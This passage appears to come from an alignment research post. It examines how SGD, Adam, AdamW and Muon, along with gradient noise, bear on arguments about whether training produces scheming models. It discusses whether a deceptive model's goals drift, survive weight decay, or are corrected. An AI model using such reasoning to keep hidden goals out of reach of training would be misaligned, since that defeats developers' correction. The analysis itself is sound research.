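Let g be the gradient and Δ a change in the parameters. If Δ is small, it alters the loss by about g·Δ, the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its parameter. A norm, written ‖Δ‖, is a rule that gives Δ a length. Steepest descent under a norm, as Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) define it in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, takes the step that minimises

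g·Δ + (k/2)·‖Δ‖²

where the constant k sets how heavily long steps count against the gain.

With the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares), this rule is gradient descent. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change of length r that lowers the loss most points directly against the gradient, and it lowers the loss by r·‖g‖. The expression −r·‖g‖ + (k/2)·r² is smallest at r = ‖g‖/k, so the step is −g/k, which is gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/k.

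The length of a change can also be measured as the largest distance that any one parameter moves. Every parameter can then move by r while the length stays r. The loss falls most when each parameter moves the full distance r against the sign of its own gradient, so the best step is −r·sign(g). This is sign descent, and Adam reduces to it when β1 and β2 are both zero. The minimisation also sets r to the sum of the absolute gradient entries divided by k, but in practice sign descent uses a planned learning rate instead.

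Without momentum, Muon's step is steepest descent under the spectral norm. The spectral norm of a change to a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most the change can alter the layer's output for an input of length 1. Bernstein and Newhouse prove the steepest-descent result for Shampoo, an older optimiser that takes the same step, UVᵀ, once its running sums are switched off. They justify using this norm on the grounds that, in a linear model with squared error, the spectral norm of a weight change limits how far the loss can rise above its straight-line prediction.

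The table uses the gradient with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) again. It lists how much each step lowers the loss, to first order, when the step is rescaled to length 1 under each norm.

| Step | Euclidean length 1 | Largest entry 1 | Spectral norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 4.47 | 6.67 | 5 |
| Adam, sign form | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Muon | 4.24 | 6 | 6 |

The claim that training makes the most useful small change is true of SGD, Adam and Muon in their simplified forms. But each optimiser measures the size of a change with a different norm, so the most useful small change is different for each.

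The difference is greatest for changes that involve many weights. Suppose one skill depends on a single weight with a gradient of 1, and another depends on a million weights with gradients of 0.001 each. An SGD step lowers the loss equally through both skills, since a million times 0.001² is 1. A sign step lowers it a thousand times as much through the second skill, because each of the million weights moves as far as the single one. Hubinger compares how many changes training has to make to reach each kind of model. If that means how many weights have to move, the number matters much less under Adam, which can move all of them at once.

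Adam only approximates sign descent. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) compares SGD, Adam and Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, on a language model with 160 million parameters. Signum closed 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam in how well the model predicted text, but it was effectively 25% slower than Adam. Sign descent approximates the direction of Adam's steps well, but it is less accurate for details that depend on Adam's running averages.

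### Weak but steady gradients

If two parameters have steady gradients of 1 and 0.000001, SGD moves the first a million times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003, Adam moves both by about 0.3 in a thousand steps.

The constant ε limits this effect. A steady gradient g produces a step of η·g/(g + ε). With the common setting ε = 10⁻⁸, a gradient of 10⁻⁶ gets 99% of the full step η, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ gets half, and a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ gets 1%. With DeepSeek's setting of 10⁻²⁰, all three get almost the full step.

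Muon equalises singular directions instead of single weights, and it too equalises very weak ones only partly. If the largest singular value is 1 after scaling, DeepSeek's ten Newton–Schulz rounds raise a value of 0.0001 to almost exactly 1, but raise 0.000001 only to about 0.08. A direction a million times weaker than the strongest therefore moves about a thirteenth as far, compared with a millionth as far under SGD.

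In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that equalising gradients can change which inputs a network learns to use. They study a two-layer network that sorts points into two classes. One input separates the classes fairly well by itself, and a second helps only if the boundary between them can bend. Gradient descent turns every neuron towards the first input, so the boundary is straight. Sign descent moves each neuron's two weights by equal amounts, however weak the second input's gradient is, and the network learns to use both inputs. The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified loss and a fixed output layer.

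Gradient noise limits the effect more than ε does. If a parameter's gradient has mean μ and varies between batches with standard deviation σ, Adam moves the parameter in a consistent direction at about η·μ/√(μ² + σ²) per step. If μ is 10⁻⁶ and σ is 10⁻³, this is a thousandth of η. Over Kimi K2's roughly 230,000 pre-training steps, the parameter would drift by 230η, while noise would move it about 480η in a random direction, so the signal would still be hard to detect at the end. Under Adam, a signal is therefore weak if it is small compared with its noise, whatever its absolute size.

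This affects Xu's premise that correcting a goal brings diminishing returns. Suppose that a proxy goal already agrees with the intended goal in 99% of examples, that some weights matter only in the remaining 1%, and that each of those examples gives them the same gradient. SGD then moves these weights a hundredth as fast as it would if every example gave that gradient. Adam divides their average gradient by its root mean square over many batches, which gives a speed of

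η·√( pB / (pB + 1 − p) )

where p is the share of examples that matter and B is the batch size. With p = 0.01, the speed is 10% of η for a batch of one, 49% for a batch of 32 and 99.7% for a batch of 16,000. In a large batch, about 160 examples pull in the same direction every time, and Adam moves the weights almost as fast as if all 16,000 did.

The calculation assumes that the goal has weights of its own. If the same weights also help with ordinary prediction, the gradients from the other 99% of examples add to the denominator and may outweigh the correction. Adam also speeds up rare improvements in the model's knowledge in the same way that it speeds up correction of the goal. Xu's argument requires that learning about the world outpace correction of the goal because it reduces the loss more. Under Adam with large batches, how much a change reduces the loss is a poor guide to how fast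 it happens, so a defender of the argument would have to show that the correction's gradient is inconsistent, or that it competes with stronger gradients for the same weights.

Some arguments also claim that training barely changes parts of a model that have a small gradient, such as the goals of a model that already complies with training. Under SGD this follows from the update rule. Under Adam it depends on why the gradient is small. A tiny gradient that always has the same sign moves a weight by nearly the full learning rate at each step. If the gradient is exactly zero on every example, only weight decay moves the weight. If the gradient is zero on average but fluctuates from batch to batch, the weight wanders at random. With a learning rate of η = 2 × 10⁻⁴ and fluctuations of 10⁻⁶, a weight wanders by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 100,000 steps under SGD. Under Adam it wanders by about 0.06, or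 about 0.03 with a weight decay of 0.1, and the Adam figures would be the same for fluctuations of 10⁻³. A deceptive model's goals could therefore drift during training even if no goal earns more reward than another, though this mechanism doesn't push them towards what developers want.

### What weight decay does to an unused weight

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ = 0.99997 at each step. A weight with no gradient then loses half its size in about 23,000 steps, and after 100,000 steps about 5% of it remains:

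0.99997^100,000 ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

SGD with the same weight decay and learning rate would shrink unused machinery just as much, so the claim that such machinery survives training depends more on weight decay than on the choice of optimiser. The sum of the learning rates over the run, multiplied by the decay coefficient λ, determines how much it shrinks. At Kimi K2's peak rate, 230,000 steps of pre-training would leave 1% of it, or slightly more given the lower rates near the end of the run. Fine-tuning for 1,000 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay of 0.1 would remove only 0.1%.

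AdamW can preserve a weight that is only slightly useful, despite weight decay. Let c be the average of Adam's normalised step, which is near 1 for a perfectly consistent gradient and near 0 for pure noise. Decay and gradient balance when λ·|w| = c. For λ = 0.1 and a weight of 0.05, this happens at c = 0.005. Under SGD with the same decay, the gradient itself must average 0.005. A gradient of 10⁻⁶ with little noise would therefore preserve the weight under AdamW, but under SGD the weight would shrink almost to zero.

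This calculation does not show that weight decay removes a schemer's goals, for two reasons. First, a schemer performs well in training because of its goal, so if shrinking the relevant weights raised the training loss, the gradient would oppose the decay. Second, normalisation layers rescale their inputs, so if all the weights feeding such a layer shrink by the same factor, the network's output hardly changes.

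### How the norm affects the end of training

Because c can hardly exceed 1 on average, the balance λ·|w| = c also limits the size of every weight to 1/λ. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) proved a theorem about how this limit shapes the solution. They assume that AdamW uses all the data at every step, that β1 is no larger than β2, and that the learning rate never rises but adds up to infinity over time. Under these assumptions, if the weights converge, they converge to a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in size. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), that point is the constrained minimum.

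The sign form shows why. One step of sign descent with weight decay equals

w ← (1 − ηλ)·w + ηλ·(−sign(g)/λ)

This rule moves the weights a small fraction of the way towards a corner of a box, where every weight is either 1/λ or −1/λ. It is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for minimising a function inside a fixed region.

Xie and Li tested the ceiling on a small two-layer transformer, using all the training text at each step. With λ set to 1 and 2, the largest weight approached the ceilings of 1 and 0.5 for three settings of β1 and β2, and again when they used half the text per step. With the common defaults of β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, it exceeded both ceilings. Their bound requires ηλ to be much smaller than 1 − β2 unless β1 and β2 are about equal. The defaults didn't meet this condition, because ηλ was at least 0.003 and 1 − β2 was 0.001. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AdamW settings do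 meet it, with ηλ at 0.00002 and 1 − β2 at 0.05. But at λ = 0.1 the ceiling is 10, and Xie and Li expect large gradient noise to keep weights below it.

For Muon, *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) derives the equivalent limit, a spectral norm of at most 1/λ for each weight matrix. Rescaling the updates changes this limit. DeepSeek scales them so that a typical entry has size 0.18, which multiplies the update of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by about 11.5 and raises the limit from 10 to about 115.

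These norms conflict with one common meaning of simplicity, which is using few parameters. A solution with a million weights of size 1 has the same largest weight as a solution with one such weight, but its Euclidean length is a thousand times greater. AdamW's constraint limits only the size of the largest weight, so it doesn't support the argument that training favours goals that take up few parameters.

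Without weight decay, a different set of theorems applies. Once a classifier gets every training example right, growing all its weights can still lower its logistic loss by making its answers more confident. The weights keep growing, but their direction can converge, and that direction determines how the classifier labels new inputs. The margin is the classifier's confidence on its least confident training example after rescaling the weights to length 1, so it depends on which norm measures length.

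Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend earlier margin theorems to optimisers with momentum. They show that gradient descent, Adam and Muon all tend towards large margins, each under its own norm. If the only training example has input (2, 1) and the classifier computes 2a + b, maximising the margin means finding the weights a and b that satisfy 2a + b = 1 and are smallest under the optimiser's norm.

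| Optimiser | Norm that defines the margin | Solution for the input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Euclidean | (0.4, 0.2) |
| Signum, and Adam with ε = 0 | Largest coordinate | (1/3, 1/3) |
| Muon | Largest spectral norm of any weight matrix | (0.4, 0.2) |

The first two solutions are the ones that gradient descent and Adam reached on the line 2a + b = 5, divided by five. Equal weights keep the largest coordinate as small as possible. Both classifiers get the training example right, but they classify the input (−2, 3) differently, with the Euclidean one outputting −0.2 and the other 1/3. Muon reaches the same solution as gradient descent here because the spectral norm of a single row is its Euclidean length. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* proves that, starting from zero on one example, Muon also reaches this kind of solution when the output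 is a vector. Muon and gradient descent can reach different solutions once several examples pull a matrix in different directions.

Gronich and Vardi also cover training that uses Muon for the matrices and Adam for the remaining parameters, as DeepSeek's does. The relevant norm is then the larger of two numbers. The first is the largest coordinate of the Adam parameters. The second is the largest spectral norm of the Muon matrices, multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. Changing one learning rate therefore changes which solution has the largest margin.

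They tested the predictions by training two-layer networks on 2,048 images of handwritten digits to tell even digits from odd ones, stopping when the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest margin in the Euclidean norm, Signum and Adam in the coordinate norm, and Muon in the spectral norm. Signum's coordinate-norm margin was larger than Adam's, as expected if Adam's bias comes from its resemblance to sign descent.

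These results are sensitive to details that seem minor, such as the constant ε in Adam's denominator, which hardly affects ordinary training. Gronich and Vardi set ε to zero in their theorem about Adam. Earlier work on a version of Adam without momentum used a positive ε and arrived at the Euclidean margin instead. As the loss approaches zero, so do the gradients, and ε eventually dominates the denominator, making the method behave like gradient descent.

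Batch size can also affect which change training makes first. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied Adam with one example per step on linear classifiers. Suppose two examples give the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −0.8). Their average is (1, 0.1), so full-batch Adam moves both parameters about equally. With one example per step, Adam divides by the typical size of the separate gradients, which is about 1 for the first parameter and 0.91 for the second. The average movement is then roughly (1, 0.11), close to gradient descent's direction.

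Baek and colleagues prove that on data where each example's coordinates all have the same absolute value, per-sample Adam converges to the Euclidean solution while full-batch Adam converges to the largest-coordinate one. On random data with 10 points in 50 dimensions, per-sample Adam reached a third direction that depends on the data. On another constructed dataset, it reached the largest-coordinate solution. Signum keeps its coordinate bias at any batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1, and earlier work found that SGD keeps its Euclidean bias at any batch size. Large models are trained with batch sizes between one example and the full dataset, but the general result of Baek and colleagues covers only a batch size of one with β2 approaching 1.

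The margin theorems assume the model can classify every training example correctly and that training continues indefinitely. Pre-training a language model satisfies neither assumption. The same words can continue in several ways, so no model can give every next token a probability near 1, and the loss levels off well above zero. The learning rates in the theorems must also add up to infinity, whereas Kimi K2's add up to less than 50. Gronich and Vardi further assume that the network is smooth, that scaling all its weights scales the output by a fixed power, and that the weights' direction converges. Even then, the limit only has to meet first-order conditions, so it may not have the largest possible margin. The theorems are therefore good evidence that the choice of optimiser can change the solution, but they do not establish which solution a pre-training run reaches. Repeated fine-tuning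 on a small dataset comes closer to meeting their assumptions.

### Identical models that Adam trains differently

The dependence on the norm also appears in the first step of training, where none of these assumptions matter. Suppose a model's output is the product u·v of two vectors, each with two entries. Rotating both vectors by the same angle leaves the output unchanged, so a copy with u = v = (1, 0) and a copy with u = v = (0.71, 0.71) both output 1. If lowering the output reduces the loss, a sign step of size η lowers the output by about 2η in the first copy and 2.83η in the second. Gradient descent lowers it by the same amount in both.

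Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, uses the term "gauge symmetry" for this hidden freedom to rotate. It occurs in every model that multiplies two matrices with nothing in between. In attention, the logits depend on the query and key weights only through their product, so rotating both in the same way within a head leaves the logits unchanged (unless the architecture normalises queries and keys separately). Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a frozen one, has the same symmetry. Singh proves that steepest descent under a norm respects the symmetry if rotating a matrix in this way leaves its norm unchanged. Such rotations preserve the Euclidean and spectral norms but can change the largest-coordinate norm.

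To test this in a transformer, Singh trained pairs of networks on addition modulo 47. The two networks in each pair differed only by a rotation within each attention head and received the same data in the same order. Control pairs started with a tiny random difference instead, to show how far rounding errors alone would separate two copies. Under Adam, the rotated copies separated at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as the control pairs. By the end of training, their query–key products differed by 56%. Under SGD, the rotated copies stayed together apart from rounding errors. Under Muon, they separated later, but so did the control pairs, which suggests numerical instability rather than a broken symmetry.

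People making path arguments usually describe a model by its behaviour and goals, then ask which change would help it most. That description does not determine the next change, because two models that behave identically on every possible input can receive different updates from Adam. SGD avoids this problem when the models differ only by a rotation, but not in general. For example, doubling u and halving v also leaves the output unchanged but alters SGD's step.

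Singh also compared the solutions that nine optimisers reached when reconstructing a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. The matrix was modelled as a product of two factors that were larger than the task required. Rank counts the independent directions in a matrix, so a low-rank solution is simple in one of the senses that alignment arguments use. At their best learning rates, the four optimisers that respect the symmetry, including gradient descent and Muon, all came closer to the true matrix than the five that do not, including Adam. Adam's relative error was 0.57. A variant of Adam with one denominator shared by all parameters reduced the error to 0.20 and the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions carry much weight, from 14.5 to 5.4.

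Most of Adam's disadvantage came from the large steps it gives to weak coordinates. Gradient descent from a small start grows strong directions first, and Adam's division weakens that ordering. Singh built another variant that respects the symmetry but still gives different rows of each factor different step sizes, and it closed only about 30% of the gap in error between Adam and the shared-denominator version. Respecting the symmetry is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good reconstruction. Shampoo with a fixed damping constant respects it but did worse than Adam at four of the five matrix sizes Singh tried, while Signum, which doesn't respect it, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough. Muon beat gradient descent when the true matrix had exactly low rank, but did worse once more than about 4% of the matrix's energy (the sum of its squared singular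 values) lay outside its three main directions.

Using smaller steps did not remove the difference between Adam and gradient descent. On satellite and aerial images with many colour bands, Singh compared the two at equal training loss while lowering the learning rate by several orders of magnitude. The distance between Adam's solution and gradient descent's stayed hundreds to thousands of times larger than the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different learning rates. In the small transformer, the changes to the query–key products had an average effective rank of 17.1 under Adam and 12.3 under SGD. We therefore cannot assume that an argument that SGD finds low-rank solutions also applies to Adam. But the matrix experiments used no weight decay, which pushes solutions towards low rank under every optimiser, so AdamW's solutions in a long run may be closer in rank to SGD's than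 Adam's are here.

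## Checking how much gradient noise a training run has

Some alignment arguments rely on the randomness of SGD's batches. Examples include Wentworth's argument that SGD drifts towards low noise and any claim that noise moves training out of sharp minima. Whether such an argument applies to a particular model depends on how much noise its gradients contained and how the optimiser processed that noise.

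### Estimating the noise scale

Averaging the gradients of b examples divides their variance by b, so larger batches carry less noise. To say when a batch counts as large, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, use the noise scale:

noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the gradient on all the data, and tr(Σ) is the variance of the single-example gradients, summed over all parameters. In a batch of this size, the noise vector is typically as long as G, and it is a tenth as long in a batch a hundred times larger.

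Computing G exactly would take a pass over all the data, but gradients at two batch sizes are enough to estimate the noise scale. The squared length of a batch's gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/b on average. Suppose this average is 11 for batches of 100 examples and 1.1 for batches of 10,000. Subtracting gives 0.0099·tr(Σ) = 9.9, so tr(Σ) is 1,000, |G|² is 1, and the noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², is 1,000 examples. A run spread over many devices already computes gradients at two batch sizes, because each device computes a gradient on its share of the batch before the devices average them. Estimates from a single step fluctuate a lot, so McCandlish and colleagues keep running averages of the estimates of tr(Σ) and |G|², then divide the first average by the second.

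They measured these values:

| Task | Noise scale at the start | Average over training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 400 images | 2,000 images |
| ImageNet (larger images) | 4,000 images | 30,000 images |
| Billion Word (text) | 1,000 tokens | 150,000 tokens |
| Dota 5v5 (video game) | 100,000 frames | 24 million frames |

The text model was an LSTM, a network design older than the transformer. Kimi K2's largest batch, 67 million tokens, is about 450 times the LSTM's average noise scale. But the noise scale rises as the loss falls, because the mean gradient shrinks while the variance changes less. Kimi K2 is a far better model of text than a 2018 LSTM, so its own noise scale is probably higher, and the ratio does not show that its gradients were almost free of noise. The developers of the largest current models do not appear to publish noise scales.

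A run's batch size gives a rough indication of its noise scale, because a developer who wants to save computation has little reason to use batches much larger than the noise scale. In the theory of McCandlish and colleagues, the best step from a batch of size b makes 1/(1 + noise scale/b) of the progress that a noiseless step would. That fraction is 50% when the batch equals the noise scale, 91% at ten times that size and 99% at a hundred times. Going from ten to a hundred times the noise scale takes ten times as much data per step for 9% more progress. Batches of 67 million tokens may therefore be a sign that the noise scale is large too.

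The timing of the measurement also matters. In the same LSTM, trained with Adam, McCandlish and colleagues briefly cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16. The noise scale rose by a factor of about 16 and fell back when they restored the settings. If large models behave similarly, the tenfold decay of the learning rate at the end of pre-training would raise their noise scale about tenfold. An early measurement would then be a poor guide to the noise scale when training settles on a solution.

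A single noise scale also averages over weights that differ greatly. If some weights get a gradient from only one sequence in 100,000, and that gradient is the same each time, their noise scale is about 100,000 sequences. Kimi K2's batches held about 16,000 sequences, so most batches would contain none that affect these weights. Arguments about scheming often concern behaviour in rare situations, where noise can be strong even if the run as a whole has little.

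### How noise enters each optimiser

Suppose the loss is ½hw², where w is a single weight and h is the curvature. The gradient on a batch is hw plus a random error with variance σ²/b, where b is the batch size and σ is the standard deviation of the single-example gradients. Near the minimum, the errors push w away from zero and the slope pulls it back, so w fluctuates around zero with a steady variance V.

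An SGD step multiplies w by 1 − ηh and adds an error with variance η²σ²/b. In the steady state, the variance is the same before and after the step:

V = (1 − ηh)²·V + η²σ²/b

If ηh is small, the solution is

V ≈ ησ² / (2hb) for SGD.

Adam without momentum divides each gradient by its root mean square, which is about σ/√b when noise dominates. It then behaves like SGD with a learning rate of η√b/σ. Putting that into the SGD result gives

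V ≈ ησ / (2h√b) for noise-dominated Adam.

With h and σ both equal to 1 and η = 0.001, the variances are:

| Batch size | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Making the batch 100 times larger cuts the variance by a factor of 100 under SGD but only by a factor of 10 under Adam. When the noise shrinks, Adam's denominator shrinks too, which raises its effective learning rate.

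*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result for sign descent by modeling training as continuous random motion with stochastic differential equations (SDEs). Its equation for the noisy phase near a minimum implies a variance about 1.25 times the Adam value above. The paper also proves that noise raises the final loss roughly in proportion to σ under sign descent and to σ² under SGD. If the noise is so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, SGD diverges, while sign descent gets only slightly worse.

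Weight decay limits the fluctuations further by adding λ to the pull towards zero. The variance under AdamW becomes η / (2(h√b/σ + λ)), which can't exceed η/(2λ) however strong the noise is. This limit explains why weight decay held the randomly wandering weight in the earlier example to about 0.03. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues also find that weight decay stabilises AdamW when noise is high.

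The Adam formula fails once the batch is so large that gradient noise no longer dominates. Even with exact gradients, sign descent oscillates across the minimum until the schedule lowers η. Some of the jitter in a large-batch run may therefore come from this oscillation rather than from the random choice of batches.

### Changing the batch size and the learning rate together

Developers rarely change the batch size alone. In the formulas above, the variance depends on η/b under SGD and on η/√b under Adam. If the batch size is multiplied by 100, the variance stays the same when the learning rate is multiplied by 100 under SGD or by 10 under Adam.

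Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derive this square-root rule for Adam and for RMSprop, which is essentially Adam without momentum. They start with a gradient that has a constant mean ḡ and noise with standard deviation s. When noise dominates, k steps of RMSprop with learning rate η move a weight by kηḡ/s on average, with a variance of kη². Multiplying the batch size by κ divides s by √κ. The mean and variance of the movement then stay the same if η is multiplied by √κ and the number of steps is divided by κ, which keeps the number of training examples constant. Malladi and colleagues prove the rule for more general losses, and their experiments on images and text support it.

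The square-root rule has limits. Malladi and colleagues show that their approximation becomes inaccurate when the noise is small compared with the gradient, and Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues argue that it is accurate mainly near minima. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025), a later heuristic derivation, concentrates on two regimes. Its result agrees with the square-root rule in one, while in the other the squared gradient of the full loss remains in the optimiser's denominator. McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate for Adam and RMSprop rose with the batch size to a power between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task, and then levelled off at batch sizes somewhat below the noise scale.

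So a model trained with a batch of 67 million tokens wasn't necessarily less affected by noise than one trained with a smaller batch. The comparison also depends on their learning rates, and developers may not have followed the rule when setting them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a batch 25% larger than DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a peak learning rate 26% lower, though the two models also differ in size.

These two models used Muon for most of their weights, and the theorems of Malladi, Monzio Compagnoni and their colleagues do not cover Muon. A first estimate comes from the fact that multiplying Muon's momentum matrix by a constant leaves its step unchanged. If noise dominates the matrix, the step's length does not depend on the noise level, and its component along the true gradient is proportional to √b/σ. Muon without momentum should therefore depend on the batch size in the same way as Adam, and for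 a 1×1 matrix it is exactly sign descent.

This estimate leaves out the effect of momentum. Muon averages the gradients before normalising, whereas Adam's denominator averages the squares of separate batch gradients and so contains the full noise of one batch. With momentum of 0.95, and a gradient that changes little over the averaging period, Muon's momentum matrix has the same relative noise as the gradient on a single batch 39 times as large. Noise may therefore stop dominating Muon's steps at a much smaller batch size than it does for Adam. This is a heuristic calculation that experiments on Muon would have to confirm.

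### Training image classifiers without noise

None of this shows that noise affects which solution training finds. The quadratic example has only one minimum, and noise only makes the weight fluctuate around it.

For years, many researchers believed that small-batch noise was what led SGD to networks that generalise well. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this by removing the noise. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, first with SGD in batches of 128 and then with all the images in every batch. With unchanged settings the full-batch network did much worse, and they closed the gap in stages:

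| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also capping the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer and more stable training recovered about 18 of the 20 missing percentage points. Most of the apparent benefit of noise therefore came from better optimisation, since the first full-batch run took only 300 steps. Adding artificial noise did not help much. Random errors added to the full-batch gradient lowered accuracy to 61%, and multiplying the gradient by random factors raised accuracy only to 79%.

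Gaining the last two points required a penalty on the squared length of the gradient for each small, fixed block of images. Earlier theoretical work had shown that SGD with a finite learning rate behaves approximately as if it minimised the loss plus such a penalty. Geiping and colleagues therefore removed the randomness but deliberately kept one of the other effects of small batches. Ordinary large-batch training adds no such penalty, so it may lose this effect along with the noise.

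Their full-batch runs still used random flips and crops of the images, so they repeated the test without any randomness. On a fixed dataset with ten altered copies of every image, full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. This is strong evidence that image classifiers can generalise well without gradient noise. But two networks with the same accuracy can misclassify different images, so equal accuracy does not show that the two methods found the same solution.

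### Noise and the speed of training

One explanation for why Adam trains language models better than SGD was that text produces heavy-tailed gradient noise, with occasional huge errors that disrupt SGD. Kunstner and others tested this in 2023 by training with the full batch, which removes the noise from sampling. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) reports that Adam still outperformed SGD in those tests, and that its advantage grew as the noise vanished.

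Srećković and colleagues then looked for conditions in which SGD performs about as well as Adam. They trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, in batches of 64, 256 or 1,024 sequences, and tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimisers. SGD with momentum came close to Adam at the smallest batch size, and the gap grew with each increase in batch size. With batches of about 16,000 tokens, SGD with momentum did slightly better than Adam on models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained for 500,000 and 850,000 steps respectively. Kimi K2's largest batch was about 4,000 times that size.

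This may be because Adam moves weights further per step when gradients are more consistent. A larger batch makes them more consistent, as in the earlier example of weights that matter in only 1% of examples, while at a given learning rate it only makes SGD less erratic. In a run with a fixed number of tokens, larger batches also mean fewer steps, so SGD falls behind. SGD largely caught up in large-batch runs when Srećković and colleagues gave it more steps, as this explanation predicts.

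Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, extended the comparison to images, graphs and DNA sequences. With the number of training examples fixed, they found that SGD usually does better below some crossover batch size and Adam does better above it. The crossover depends on the data and the architecture. On DNA, a GPT-style transformer did better with Adam at every batch size from one upwards. On a large image collection, a ResNet-50 still did better with SGD at a batch size of 65,536. Three changes to the ResNet's design made Adam better at a batch size of 1,024. Zhang and colleagues leave Muon to future work but cite a finding by Marek and others that it is effective with large batches.

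These results compare training speed, measured by how far the loss has fallen after a given amount of data. They do not show that Adam and SGD tend to reach different solutions among those with equal loss. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model with 80 passes over 10 million tokens, both optimisers brought the training loss close to zero. With a single pass over a billion tokens, SGD still had a higher loss at the end. Comparing the behaviour of the two single-pass models would mix up the effect of the optimiser with the effect of the higher loss. A test of whether an optimiser changes a model's dispositions should therefore compare models at the same loss.

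### Noise and sharpness under Adam

There is some evidence that noise affects the solution as well as the speed. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) studies how Adam's memory changes the loss it effectively minimises. The paper measures sharpness by how much the loss can rise when each parameter moves by at most a small fixed amount. To first order, this is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

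Their theory adds a small penalty on this sum to the loss, with a coefficient of the form

β1/(1 − β1) − β2/(1 − β2) + C · (noise scale / b)

where C depends on β1 and β2. A positive coefficient favours flatter regions and a negative one favours sharper regions. Without noise, only the first two terms remain. For β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95 they come to 9 − 19 = −10, and for β2 = 0.999 to −990. Full-batch Adam with these settings therefore has a bias of its own, towards sharper regions, and noise works against it.

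With β1 fixed at 0.9, the theory predicts that a higher β2 leads to flatter solutions when the batch size is below about twice the noise scale, and to sharper solutions when it is above that. Cattaneo and Shigida tested this with AdamW on a 280-million-parameter language model, trained for one pass over about 25 billion tokens. The trend in sharpness reversed between a small and a large batch size, as predicted. The derivation drops several terms and replaces the weights' separate noise levels with one average, so it predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

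Under Adam, the same change in β2 can raise or lower sharpness depending on the batch size, so it is risky to say that a large batch simply removes an effect of noise. However, this result is about sharpness, and a flatter model need not have different goals.

### The standing of arguments that need noise

Large batches alone do not refute an argument that relies on gradient noise, because the batch may be close to the noise scale, the learning rate may have risen with it, and weights that matter only in rare situations may still receive very noisy gradients. But none of these experiments links noise to a model's goals, and in Geiping and colleagues' image classifiers an explicit penalty produced the effect that many had credited to noise. The claim that noise makes scheming more or less likely in models trained with AdamW or Muon is therefore still speculative.

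Such a claim is credible only if it is supported by an estimate of the noise in the relevant weights late in training and a derivation that uses the actual optimiser's response to that noise. Results for SGD don't automatically apply to other optimisers. Wentworth's drift, for example, requires random steps that are larger in some places than in others. When noise dominates, sign descent takes steps of the same size everywhere, so in a flat region of the loss with symmetric noise, the weights would not tend to collect where the noise is weak.

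## Checking whether noise steers Adam to the same flat solutions as SGD

When many solutions fit the training data equally well, gradient noise can slowly move SGD from one to another, usually towards solutions where the loss curves less. This drift is one of the better-understood reasons to think that SGD tends to find flat minima. Adam drifts too, but it lowers a different quantity, so the two optimisers can end at different solutions.

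### How noise moves SGD along a valley

Suppose the loss is ½·h(x)·y², with parameters x and y. Every point with y = 0 has zero loss, so the x-axis is a minimiser manifold, a connected set of parameter settings that all reach the lowest training loss. It resembles the floor of a valley whose walls have curvature h(x), steeper in some places than in others. SGD drifts along the floor for the following reasons:

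1. Noise pushes y away from zero and the walls push it back. As in the earlier example with a single weight, y fluctuates with variance V ≈ ησ²/(2hb), where σ is the standard deviation of the single-example gradients and b is the batch size.
2. Away from the floor, the loss also depends on x. Its derivative with respect to x is ½·h′(x)·y², where h′ is the slope of h. Because y is squared, pushes to either side of the floor have the same effect and do not cancel. The derivative averages ½·h′(x)·V.
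3. SGD steps against this derivative, so x moves by −½·η·h′(x)·V per step on average, towards the part of the valley with gentler walls.

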